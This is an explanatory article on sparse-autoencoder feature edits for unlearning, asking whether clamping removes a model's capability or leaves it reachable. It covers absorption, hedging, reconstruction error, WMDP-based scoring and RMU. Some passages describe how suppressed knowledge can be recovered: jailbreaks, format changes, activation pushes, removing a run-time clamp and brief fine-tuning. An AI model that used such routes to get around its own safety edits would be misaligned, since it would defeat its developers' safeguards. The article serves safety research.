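# Whether feature-level interventions remove a model capability or leave it reachable

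## Features, capabilities and what removal would mean

A feature-level intervention edits a language model's internal activity along a direction that researchers have linked to a concept, such as the French language or the biology of viruses. Researchers find these directions, called features, with a small auxiliary network. They can then hold a feature at zero, or at any other value, while the model runs. The model's behaviour often changes in the way researchers would expect from the feature's label.

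The question matters in practice for unlearning, the attempt to remove chosen knowledge or skills from a model while keeping the rest. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find prompts ("jailbreaks") that get past the refusal. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, note that a model without the dangerous knowledge in its weights, the numbers fixed by training, would not have this weakness. A change in behaviour does not settle whether an edit has removed the capability or left it reachable by another route.

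### How a transformer carries information

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token's position. This vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything earlier layers have added. Each layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation. Within a layer, several attention heads move information between token positions in parallel, and then a block called the MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector into logits, one score for each possible next token, and the softmax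 function turns the logits into probabilities.

Because the stream is a sum, several components can write the same information into it, and what one of them writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. An edit at one layer acts only on what has accumulated by that point, so later layers can still add more.

### Why features overlap

A residual stream with $m$ dimensions holds at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, so a model that represents more than $m$ concepts as directions must let some of them overlap. Switching off one concept is therefore less simple than it would be if each had its own dimension. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this arrangement, called superposition, in very small networks, but noted that it was unclear how much would carry over to real ones. Superposition works when concepts are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at once.

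Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example small enough to check by hand in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features $f_1$ and $f_2$ each take the value 1 with a small probability $p$, and otherwise 0. A network stores both in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, so 1 means that only the first feature is present and −1 means that only the second is. A decoder that treats positive and negative values separately reads both features correctly unless they occur together, which happens with probability $p^2$. They then cancel, giving $h = 0$, the same value as when neither is present. A purely linear decoder does much worse, never explaining more than half of the variance of either feature, however rare the features are.

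This affects editing because shifting $h$ to hide the first feature also disturbs the evidence for the second. It also affects measurement because a poor linear reading of a concept does not show that the concept is absent.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the overlap. It takes an activation $h$, here the residual-stream vector at one layer and one position, and rewrites it as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the form that Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, use, an encoder and a decoder do this in two steps:

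$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The vector $z$ lists how strongly each feature is active. Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ is the pattern one feature responds to, and the matching column of the decoder matrix $W_{dec}$ is the direction that feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. The vectors $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$ are constant offsets. The function $\sigma$ is typically a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or a variant.

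Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained such networks (with the decoder matrix tied to the encoder matrix) to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the feature activations, weighted by the constant $\alpha$. Training therefore favours accurate reconstructions that use few features. Newer SAEs often enforce sparsity more directly. JumpReLU SAEs set feature activations below a learned threshold to zero, and TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest activations.

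The reconstruction is never perfect. Qian and Scherrer (2026) point out in *Language Defaults Before Content* that changing the features cannot alter the reconstruction error, $h - \hat{h}$. They also found a case where this limit seems to matter. In a Gemma 3 model with four billion parameters, adding one fixed direction to the residual stream at a middle layer switched the output to English, but no set of SAE features reproduced the effect. A direction can evidently change a model's behaviour without corresponding cleanly to features in the dictionary.

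Feature labels can also mislead. Chanin and colleagues examined a feature in Gemma-2-2B that appears to detect tokens beginning with "S". It does not activate on the token "short", where a feature for that word carries the first-letter information instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this because one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than two. They call the effect absorption and found it in every language-model SAE they tested, hundreds in all. Switching off the "starts with S" feature would not change the model's spelling of "short", because the feature is already inactive on that token.

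### Four meanings of "removed"

Suppose that a developer finds a feature for French and holds it at zero. Before the edit the model answered French questions in French; now it answers them in English. The developer might report that the edit removed the model's French, and could mean any of the following:

1. The output no longer appears on the tested inputs.
2. The output appears in no task format.
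3. Nobody can read the information from the model's activations.
4. Nobody can restore the capability within a stated budget.

The experiment supports only the first. The same model may still translate a French letter into English, pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question about a French passage, or complete a French verb table. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* describes a similar real case, in which a single-feature edit to Gemma 3 suppressed French production and left comprehension intact. Measuring loss alone would not separate these abilities. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), ablating French features made models much worse at predicting French text and affected other languages far less. That is good evidence of damage to French prediction, but it doesn't show whether a model can still use a French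 text to answer in English.

Conveying the content of a translation and choosing its target language may be separable abilities. Qian and Scherrer took pairs of prompts with the same content, one that the model translated well and one that it translated badly, and copied the residual-stream vector at the last position from the good run into the bad run, one layer at a time. In the Gemma model, the content began to transfer at layer 17, while the choice of a particular non-English target language settled only around layer 24. An edit aimed at the choice of language could easily leave the content unaffected.

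It is much harder to show that a model has lost a capability under every task format than to show that it fails on a test set, because a single format that still elicits the capability refutes the broader claim and testing can't cover every format. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which changing the format of the questions recovered information about the Harry Potter books from a model that had supposedly unlearned them.

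Even a model that fails in every format might still carry the information internally. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that this is possible, and the idea is simple. Softmax ignores any constant added equally to all logits. If the last linear map turns movement along some direction $v$ into such a constant, then whatever the model encodes along $v$ has no effect on the next token. More exactly, let $S$ be the sensitive information, $R$ the final hidden vector, $C$ the text so far and $Z$ the next token. They write $I(S;R)$ for mutual information, the amount by which knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $S$. Then

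$$I(S; Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S), \qquad I(S; R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ for each value of $S$, $N(\mu_S)$ measures how widely those averages spread, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise along $v$, and $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which $v$ fails to shift all logits equally. Only the first bound contains $\varepsilon$, so driving $\varepsilon$ to zero stops the leak at the output but leaves the hidden information in place. The proof covers a single decoding step with Gaussian noise. It shows that hidden information can remain when the output leaks nothing, but it doesn't show that any given unlearning method has this effect.

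*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) suggests that something similar happens in practice. For the same inputs, internal vectors before and after unlearning pointed in nearly the same direction through the first two thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only in the later ones. This does not show that the knowledge survived, because vectors that are very similar overall could still differ in a small but important way.

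Failing to read the information from a model's activations does not prove that it is gone either. The result depends on the method used to read it, as the two features stored in one number illustrate, and it covers only the activations, not the weights. Deeb and Roger give the example of RMU, an unlearning method that perturbs a model's activations on hazardous prompts. Probes, which are separate classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, score poorly on RMU models, but jailbreaks still extract the hazardous knowledge.

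Deeb and Roger define complete removal from the weights using a question whose answer no one could reliably guess: was the World Health Organization founded in 1948 or 1949? Removal is complete if the weights after unlearning would not differ in any predictable way had the true answer been 1949. Formally, if $\theta$ is the original weights, $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning and $Y$ the answer, removal is complete if and only if $I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$. This definition works well for isolated facts but badly for a skill such as French, because a skill has no single answer that could have been different. For skills, the workable definition is the fourth on the list, in which someone tries to restore the capability and measures how much effort that takes.

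The four claims do not form a strict order in which each implies the weaker ones. A model can hold readable information that is hard to turn back into behaviour. Brief training can also recover information that no probe detects. Not every purpose needs the strongest claim. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish methods that aim to eliminate knowledge from methods that accept its presence and restrict the output. They put SAE editing in the second group, and suggest that data-protection law may demand elimination while suppression may be enough for a filter on harmful content.

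Their formal goal for unlearning, however, is to match the output distribution of a model retrained without the unwanted data. Matching outputs alone would not show whether a capability was eliminated or suppressed, a criticism that *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) makes of output-based evaluation in general. Comparing internal layers with those of a retrained model would help, but it requires training a model from scratch for every unlearning request.

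### Causal handles and complete bottlenecks

*SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) draws a distinction that makes the problem precise for feature edits. Let $M$ be the model, $\mathcal{S}$ a chosen set of features, and $M_{\mathcal{S}}$ the model with those features clamped (held at fixed values during the run). Let $B$ be a yes-or-no test for the behaviour, such as "the reply is in French", where 1 means yes.

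The set $\mathcal{S}$ is a causal handle on the behaviour if changing it changes the behaviour. In the case of suppression, there are inputs $x$ for which

$$B(M(x)) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad B(M_{\mathcal{S}}(x)) = 0$$

The set is a complete bottleneck if every route to the behaviour passes through it. With the clamp on, no admissible change $\delta$ to the residual stream then brings the behaviour back: for all those inputs,

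$$B(M_{\mathcal{S}}(x;\delta)) = 0 \quad\text{for every } \delta \in \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of changes that the test allows.

A feature can be a causal handle without being a bottleneck. It is a handle if clamping it works on some inputs, but a bottleneck only if nothing in $\Delta$ can restore the behavior while the clamp is in place. Suppose a model replies in French whenever a certain score exceeds 1. The French feature contributes 0.8 to the score, a second feature 0.3 and the reconstruction error 0.1, for a total of 1.2. Clamping the French feature to zero lowers the score to 0.4 and the model replies in English, so the feature is a causal handle. But if the other two sources contributed another 0.7, the score would rise to 1.1 and the model would reply in French again, with the feature still clamped to zero.

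In real networks, absorption can put part of a concept into features that the experimenter did not clamp, and later layers can write to the residual stream after the clamp. A successful intervention is strong evidence of a feature's causal role, and ranks fifth on Shi and colleagues' proposed six-level scale of claims about features. But it is evidence only about the pathway the experimenter intervened on, and other pathways need their own tests.

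Whether a set of features counts as a bottleneck depends heavily on the choice of $\Delta$. With no limit, an experimenter could overwrite the whole vector with one taken from a French conversation, and no set would ever qualify. Cui and colleagues therefore limit the size of the change and forbid movement along the encoder directions of the clamped features. Even then, an optimised change might supply the answer from outside instead of reopening a route that the model already had.

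### Reachable by whom, and at what cost

In general, whether a capability counts as removed depends on what the test allows. A capability is reachable if someone with a stated kind of access can restore it within a stated budget. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) distinguishes attacks on a model's hidden activations from attacks on its weights. Ordinary prompting is a third kind of access.

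| Access | What a person can do | How to count the cost | The French example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Reword the request, change its format, add examples | Number of attempts | Supply half a French sentence and ask for the rest |
| Activations | Add to the residual stream while the model runs | Size of the change, optimisation steps | Push towards French along directions the clamp does not cover |
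| Weights | Drop the clamp, or train the model further | Training examples, steps, computing time | Train briefly on a few pages of French |

A customer of a hosted chatbot usually has the first kind of access. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has all three, and a clamp applied at run time is hardly an obstacle for them. Shi and colleagues note that such interventions leave the trained weights intact, so that person can just run the model without the clamp. An edit built into the weights takes more work to undo, but it can still be easy. *Model Tampering Attacks* cites an experiment in which fine-tuning (further training) on as few as ten examples jailbroke GPT-3.5.

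With enough training, any capability is reachable, because enough French text will teach French to a model that never had any. The amount of training needed to restore a capability should therefore be compared with the amount needed to learn it from nothing. Relearning tests retrain a model briefly to see how fast a skill returns, and Deeb and Roger criticise many existing ones for lacking this baseline. Without it, a count of training steps doesn't show whether the information was hidden or gone. This makes "The model's French has been removed" an incomplete statement. A version that others could check would report that a thousand varied prompts produced no French, and that retraining took as much text as teaching a model that had never seen the language.

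## How a feature edit works and what it leaves untouched

To try to remove knowledge through features, researchers usually pick features that are active mainly on the unwanted material and override their values while the model runs. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) used this method on two small models from Google's Gemma family to suppress answers to questions about hazardous biology. Several steps in the method limit what the edit can change.

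### The steps of an edit

1. Run the model on a forget set and a retain set, and pass the residual-stream vector at each token position through the SAE. Farrell and colleagues used text related to biological weapons as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set.
2. Work out how often each feature is active on each set. Discard features that are active on more than, say, 1% of the retain tokens, and rank the rest by how often they are active on the forget set.
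3. Take the top $N$ features. Farrell and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 50.
4. Choose a value to replace each feature's activation: zero, an average, a fixed negative number, or the activation multiplied by a negative factor.
5. Decode the altered features into a vector and add the reconstruction error back.
6. Put the result in place of the original residual-stream vector and let the later layers run as usual.

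Ranking by frequency favours broad features, so a feature active only on the name of one virus will rank low, even if the model can't answer questions about that virus without it. The retain threshold excludes features that are also active on ordinary text, such as one for general cell biology, although hazardous answers may depend on them too.

Researchers can instead rank features by their effect on the output. Let $m$ be a measure of the behaviour, such as a logit difference (the model's score for one possible next token minus its score for another). Measuring the effect of a feature exactly takes a separate run of the model with that feature changed. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, describe a shortcut that estimates the effects of all features at once. If $z_i$ is the feature's activation and $c$ the new value, then

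$$m(z_i \leftarrow c) - m \;\approx\; \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}\,(c - z_i)$$

The estimate assumes that the rest of the network responds in proportion to the edit, which is only roughly true. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) compared a similar estimate with real ablations in case studies on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model and found a correlation of 0.8.

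Both rankings score features one at a time, while the edit changes them together. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that later layers can make the effects of two features reinforce or suppress each other, so the joint effect may not equal the sum of the separate ones. Researchers choose the number of features by trial and error. For a variant of the recipe, *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) found that 20 features worked best. With 10, the edit sometimes suppressed too little, and with 30, a strong clamp began to harm other knowledge.

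### How far to push a feature

Farrell and colleagues closely examined one feature at layer 9 of the 18-layer Gemma-2B. It is active on text about evolution, natural selection and adaptation, and its activation reached at most 10.88 on their biology questions. They took a multiple-choice question about antibiotic resistance in bats, which the model answered correctly with more than 99% probability, and clamped the feature to progressively lower values. Clamping it to zero had no noticeable effect, and clamping it to −5 had very little. Between −10 and −15, probability began to shift from the correct answer to one of the wrong ones. At around −18 to −20, the model gave that wrong answer more than 99% probability.

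An activation of zero represents text without the concept, because the SAE's encoder ends in a function that never outputs a negative activation. A negative clamp pushes the vector past zero, in the direction opposite to the concept, and perhaps to a place that ordinary text never takes it. For example, Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature that is active on bugs in computer code to −5 times its maximum. Given a program containing a bug, the model then predicted the output that the program would have produced without the bug.

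Farrell and colleagues clamped a feature only at positions where it was already active, so the SAE encoder determined when to intervene and the feature's direction determined what the intervention did. To test whether the direction mattered, they intervened at the same positions but pushed along the directions of randomly chosen features instead. This suppressed far fewer answers than the original edit in Gemma-2-2B, but worked as well as the original in the older Gemma-2B. In Gemma-2B, at least, the clamp may work largely by disrupting the computation whenever biology comes up, which would not require removing any particular knowledge.

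### The edited activation

Let $h$ be the residual-stream vector at one position, $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$, and $b$ the SAE's constant offset. Writing $\epsilon = h - \hat{h}$ for the reconstruction error, the original vector is

$$h = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + \epsilon$$

The edit gives each feature in the chosen set $\mathcal{S}$ a new value $c_i$ and keeps everything else. In the form that Cui and colleagues describe as standard practice, the edited vector is

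$$h' = b + \sum_{i \notin \mathcal{S}} z_i d_i + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{S}} c_i d_i + \epsilon$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives a shorter form:

$$h' = h + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{S}} (c_i - z_i)\, d_i$$

The edit moves the vector only along the directions of the chosen features. The error $\epsilon$ and the contributions of all the other features are the same in $h'$ as in $h$, whatever values the experimenter picks.

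Researchers add the error back because the edit would otherwise alter the vector even at positions where it changes no feature. Marks and colleagues found that deleting the error from the residual stream severely disrupts a model, so an edit that dropped it would do far more damage than intended. Adding it back confines the edit to its target but also leaves in place whatever the error carries.

For example, suppose feature 1 points along (1, 0, 0) with activation 5, feature 2 points along (0, 1, 0) with activation 2, the error is (0, 0, 0.5) and the offset is zero. The vector is then (5, 2, 0.5). A later component multiplies the three coordinates by the weights (1, 0, 4), adds the results, and produces the behaviour if the total exceeds 1. Before the edit, the total is 5 + 0 + 2 = 7. The table shows what happens as the experimenter changes feature 1, assuming its average activation on general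 text is 1.

| New value of feature 1 | Edited vector | Score | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (no edit) | (5, 2, 0.5) | 7 | Occurs |
| 1 (average) | (1, 2, 0.5) | 3 | Occurs |
| 0 | (0, 2, 0.5) | 2 | Occurs |
| −3 (fixed clamp) | (−3, 2, 0.5) | −1 | Stops |
| −5 (activation times −1) | (−5, 2, 0.5) | −3 | Stops |

Feature 1 supplies 5 of the original 7 points, so a ranking by effect would put it first. Setting it to zero leaves 2 points, which all come from the error because the later component gives that small coordinate a large weight. Setting feature 2 to zero as well changes nothing. The dictionary contains no other features, so zeroing features cannot stop this behaviour.

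The clamp at −3 does stop it, by outweighing the error's 2 points. But those points are still there, so another component with weights (0, 0, 4) would score 2 and act as before. The clamp also depends on the detector. If feature 1 is inactive from the start on a prompt, a clamp that engages only on active features does nothing, and the score stays at 2.

On the bat question, too, a value of zero had no effect but a large negative value did. The reconstruction error could have carried the answer there, but so could other features.

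### What the reconstruction error carries

The size of the error varies widely between SAEs. Qian and Scherrer measured its length as a percentage of the whole activation's length at the last token of their prompts. It was 4% to 10% for a Gemma 3 model, 27% to 55% for a Qwen model and 45% to 74% for a Llama model. Any feature edit therefore leaves a large part of the Llama model's activation vector untouched.

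*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that the error has structure, so it can't be dismissed as harmless random noise. In SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, a linear map from the activation to the error predicted about half of the error, evidently because the SAEs repeatedly missed the same directions. Larger SAEs also tended to have high error on the same passages of text as smaller ones.

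A bigger dictionary would probably capture some of this, but perhaps not all of it. When SAEs grew but the number of active features was held fixed, the part that the linear map could not predict stayed about the same size in the middle layers of the Gemma models. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on that part alone, and it reconstructed its input less well and gave less interpretable features than one trained on the predictable part. Both parts affected next-token predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so later layers depend on both.

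Some of the error can also lie along the direction of the clamped feature. The sparsity penalty in older SAEs pushes activations down, so a concept present at strength 5 might register as 4.5. Setting the feature to zero then subtracts 4.5 and leaves 0.5 of the concept in the stream.

The reconstruction error does not carry every behaviour, however. Marks and colleagues found that ablating a few features wiped out a model's performance on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing between "has" and "have", even with all the reconstruction errors left in place. Cui and colleagues report the opposite for refusals, where the behaviour they recovered after a clamp ran mainly through the error. Each behaviour therefore has to be tested to see whether the error carries it.

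### Why a dictionary misses part of a concept

A feature edit can also miss a concept because the dictionary has no feature for it. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but they found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE, which had 34 million features. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. They estimated that a dictionary needs around a billion working features before it has one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The model can still represent such a concept by combining broader features. This is a problem for unlearning, because detailed hazardous knowledge tends to be rare in training text, and there may be no single feature to clamp.

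When a matching feature exists, it may match only roughly. Nobody knows the true directions inside a language model, so *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) used synthetic data built from 256 known directions. None of 200 training runs recovered them all. In the best configuration, the cosine similarity between a typical direction and its closest learned feature was only 0.73, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Removing everything along such a feature would leave $1 - 0.73^2$, or about 47%, of the true direction's strength.

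Qian and Scherrer found a similar problem in a real model. At layer 15 of Gemma 3, the 50 top-ranked features accounted for 48% of the direction that switches the output to English. Doubling the number of features raised this share only to 54%.

Three processes in SAE training help to explain why one concept ends up in several places.

#### Splitting

A larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) often has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in an SAE with one million features, two in an SAE with four million, and eleven in an SAE with 34 million. Clamping only one of the eleven would leave most of the concept in place.

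Chanin and colleagues found a smaller case of splitting in Gemma-2-2B, where one feature responds to tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". They detect splits by training a classifier that may use only a few features. If adding a feature raises the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) by more than 0.03, they count that feature as part of the concept. Splitting is fairly easy to deal with, because each piece still has a recognisable meaning and an experimenter can clamp all the pieces.

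#### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice because the main feature looks complete. Chanin and colleagues reproduced it in a four-feature SAE trained on artificial data made from four perpendicular concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned each one correctly. They then changed the data so that concept B occurred only with concept A, just as the word "short" always starts with "S". After this change, the feature for A stayed inactive whenever B was present, and the feature for B pointed along A and B combined.

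Setting the feature for A to zero works on inputs that contain only A, but not on inputs that contain both A and B, because the feature for B still writes A into the residual stream. A negative clamp that applies only to active features would also fail on those inputs, because the feature for A is inactive there.

To check whether real models use absorbed information, Chanin and colleagues asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of "short" and ablated features one by one. The feature for the word "short" had by far the largest effect on the answer. They then removed the "starts with S" component from that feature's direction and repeated the ablation. The effect disappeared, so the model had been using the letter information inside the word feature.

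This feature's cosine similarity with the "starts with S" direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it was about five times as active, which made up the difference. Ranking features by how closely they align with a concept can therefore miss one that matters just as much on particular words. Absorption became more common in wider and sparser SAEs, and the researchers think their measure understates it because it counts only cases in which a single feature replaces the main one.

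#### Hedging

Narrow dictionaries have a different problem, described in *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025): an SAE with too few features tends to blend correlated concepts. The simplest experiment used two perpendicular concepts, A and B, and an SAE with only one feature. When the concepts occurred independently, the feature matched A exactly. When B occurred only together with A, the feature still pointed mainly towards A but included about a quarter as much of B. When B tended to occur without A, the feature included a negative amount of B. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help in either correlated case, because the reconstruction term in the training objective causes the blending. Getting both concepts partly right gives a smaller squared error than getting one exactly right and ignoring the other.

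They looked for the same effect in SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They added 64 new features to a trained SAE, continued the training, and measured how far the old features shifted along the new features' directions compared with random directions. If the old features had contained nothing of the new concepts, they should not have shifted. The shift was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but it was still present with 65,536. In one case, the new feature responded to stylesheet links in web pages, and the old feature that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

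Clamping a blended feature disturbs the correlated concept but leaves most of it in the residual stream, because the dictionary has no separate feature for it. Changing the dictionary's size only replaces one problem with another, since wider SAEs show more absorption and narrower ones show more hedging.

### Zero, mean and the component that looks responsible

When a concept is spread over many features, the replacement value affects what an experiment can prove. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) note in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, that pushing a few key features hard can change behaviour even when many others carry the same concept. Setting features to zero removes the concept's influence only if the experimenter has found every feature that carries it, so the paper uses zero ablation to test whether a set of features is complete. A successful negative clamp is weaker evidence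 of completeness, as the three-number example showed.

Zero has a drawback of its own when researchers use ablation to find out which part of a network is responsible for something. Suppose that two attention heads raise the activation of a feature that responds to repeated names. Head A adds 4 on every prompt. Head B adds 3 when a name repeats and nothing otherwise, which gives it an average of 1 across all prompts. On a prompt with a repeated name, the two methods give these results:

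| Head | Normal contribution | Drop under zero ablation | Drop under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Zero ablation points to head A, and mean ablation points to head B. Both calculations are correct. Zero ablation measures everything a head contributes, including a constant unrelated to names. Mean ablation keeps that constant and measures only what the head adds on this prompt compared with a typical one, so it is the better choice for finding where the model detects repeated names.

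Zeroing head A also puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, because the head always adds 4. Later layers may then behave in ways that are weak evidence of the head's normal role.

Zero ablation and mean ablation nearly agree for sparse features, which are inactive on most tokens. A feature that is active on 1% of tokens with a strength of 5 has an average of 0.05, which is close to zero. But the average depends on the text used to compute it. If a biology feature has an activation of 5 throughout the forget set, its average over that set is also 5. Mean ablation with this value would change nothing on that set, and the feature would seem irrelevant to biology.

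For pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", Marks and colleagues replace a feature's value with its value from the other prompt. For single prompts, they set it to zero. When they test a whole set of features, they set everything outside the set to its average at each position.

This difference matters for edits because someone who trusted zero ablation in the example would turn off head A. That would lower the feature by 4 on every prompt but leave the head that distinguishes repeated names unchanged.

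## Unlearning tests and what a lower score shows

Researchers usually judge a feature edit with two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on the knowledge the model should lose and one on unrelated subjects. If accuracy falls on the first set and holds on the second, they report that the model has unlearned the topic. Most of these reports use the same two benchmarks.

### Questions to forget and questions to keep

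The questions a model is meant to forget usually come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions. They test specialist knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a stand-in for hazardous capability. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions on subjects such as genetics and virology. The questions the model should still be able to answer come from MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a general exam with 14,042 questions, according to *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Studies of feature edits normally use only a few MMLU subjects.

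Guessing gives 25% on either benchmark, so many of a small model's correct answers may be lucky guesses. Farrell and colleagues found that Gemma-2B answered 560 of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, or 44%. If the model either knew an answer or guessed, about 240 of those 560 would be luck and would reflect no knowledge that an edit could remove. They therefore kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options, which left 172 for Gemma-2B. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* applied the same filter to Gemma-2-2B and kept 522. On the filtered set, the unedited model scores 100% by construction, and a model that guesses still scores 25%.

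The filter removes questions that the model answers correctly only because it favours a particular letter, but it keeps questions whose wording hints at the answer. The longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP-Bio questions. When Farrell and colleagues deleted the question and showed Gemma-2B only the options, it still chose correctly in all 24 orders for 39 of the 172 questions. The model may have used biology for some of these, since it might recognise the only true statement among four. It may have answered others from clues in the wording alone. If it answered all 39 that way, an edit that removed only its biology knowledge would leave those 39 correct, plus about a quarter of the other 133 by chance, for a score of about 42%. A score close to 25% would then mean that the edit had damaged more than biology knowledge.

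### The SAEBench unlearning score

Karvonen and colleagues turned this procedure into a single number for each SAE. They try every combination of two thresholds for discarding features that are active on ordinary text, two numbers of features (10 and 20) and four clamp strengths, which makes 16 settings. They discard any setting that leaves accuracy on the filtered MMLU questions at 99% or below, and take the lowest WMDP-Bio accuracy among the rest. Higher scores mean stronger unlearning, so the score amounts to

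$$\text{score} = 1 - \min_{s \,:\, A_{\text{keep}}(s) > 0.99} A_{\text{forget}}(s)$$

where $s$ is a setting and the two $A$ terms are accuracies on the filtered questions. Suppose that one setting brings WMDP-Bio accuracy down to 40% but MMLU accuracy to 98%, and a gentler one gives 70% and 99.5%. The first breaks the limit, so the SAE scores 0.30.

The limit on side effects is strict, but it covers only US history, geography, computer science and human ageing, not biology. An edit that destroyed a model's knowledge of school-level biology along with its hazardous knowledge could still pass.

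The score also depends heavily on where researchers intervene. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs at the latest layers they tested, layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, scored near zero at every dictionary size, while SAEs at earlier layers scored higher. Each model has the same knowledge whichever layer is chosen. For a spelling task, they note that the relevant information has moved to the final token position by the later layers, so changing features at the original word no longer has any effect. Something similar may happen with biology questions.

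A high score is meaningless if the model had little to unlearn. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, report unlearning scores between 0.71 and 0.80 for GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M, which do very badly on MMLU. Guessing would give 0.75. Their scores for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B run from 0.88 to 0.95, which would put accuracy at 5% to 12%, far below chance. Either the edited models systematically chose wrong answers, which would be bias rather than ignorance, or the scale is reversed. Zhu and colleagues describe subtracting the original score from one so that higher is better, but the SAEBench score already works that way.

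### Clamping compared with weight editing

The study by Farrell and colleagues is the starting point for most of this work. Having found that zeroing features was not enough and that the edit needed strong negative clamps, they compared clamping with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which changes the model's weights. RMU trains a few layers to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h'(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h'(x_r) - h(x_r) \rVert^2$$

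Here $h$ is the original model's activation at a chosen layer and $h'$ is the activation in the model being trained. The first term pushes activations on forget text $x_f$ towards a fixed random direction $u$, scaled up by $c$. The second term keeps activations on retain text $x_r$ close to their original values, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Neither term refers to any fact or answer. RMU causes wrong answers by scrambling the model's internal state when the topic comes up.

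Farrell and colleagues found that RMU and clamping SAE features lowered Gemma-2-2B's WMDP-Bio accuracy to similar levels. Clamping reduced accuracy on the MMLU questions more than RMU did, but it did less harm to the model's predictions on 50,000 tokens of ordinary web text. They concluded that clamping had side effects similar to or larger than RMU's, and that either SAEs or the way researchers intervene on them would have to improve.

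Their data also show that wrong answers can arise in more than one way. After RMU, Gemma-2B chose option A on 62% of questions, up from 25%, which looks like a default response rather than lost facts. Clamping had a different effect on the question about antibiotic resistance in bats. The edited model got it wrong in 19 of the 24 possible orders of the answer options, about as often as guessing would, yet in the original order it gave one wrong option almost all the probability. Farrell and colleagues distinguish destroying an answer, which should leave the model guessing, from swapping it for another, which should leave the model consistently wrong. Across features and questions, the edit worked in anywhere from 2 to 24 of the orders.

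### What researchers have found since

Later clamping methods outperform RMU on these tests, mainly by intervening more selectively. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* introduced Dynamic SAE Guardrails, which calculates the share of tokens in a prompt on which at least one chosen feature is active. If that share exceeds a threshold, set at the 95th percentile for ordinary text, the method clamps all the chosen features to a large negative value at every token. Otherwise it does not intervene. The table gives each method's best result on Gemma-2-2B with at least 99% of MMLU accuracy preserved. The last column corrects for guessing by showing how much of the range between 25% and 100% remains.

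| Method | WMDP-Bio accuracy | MMLU accuracy | WMDP-Bio above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
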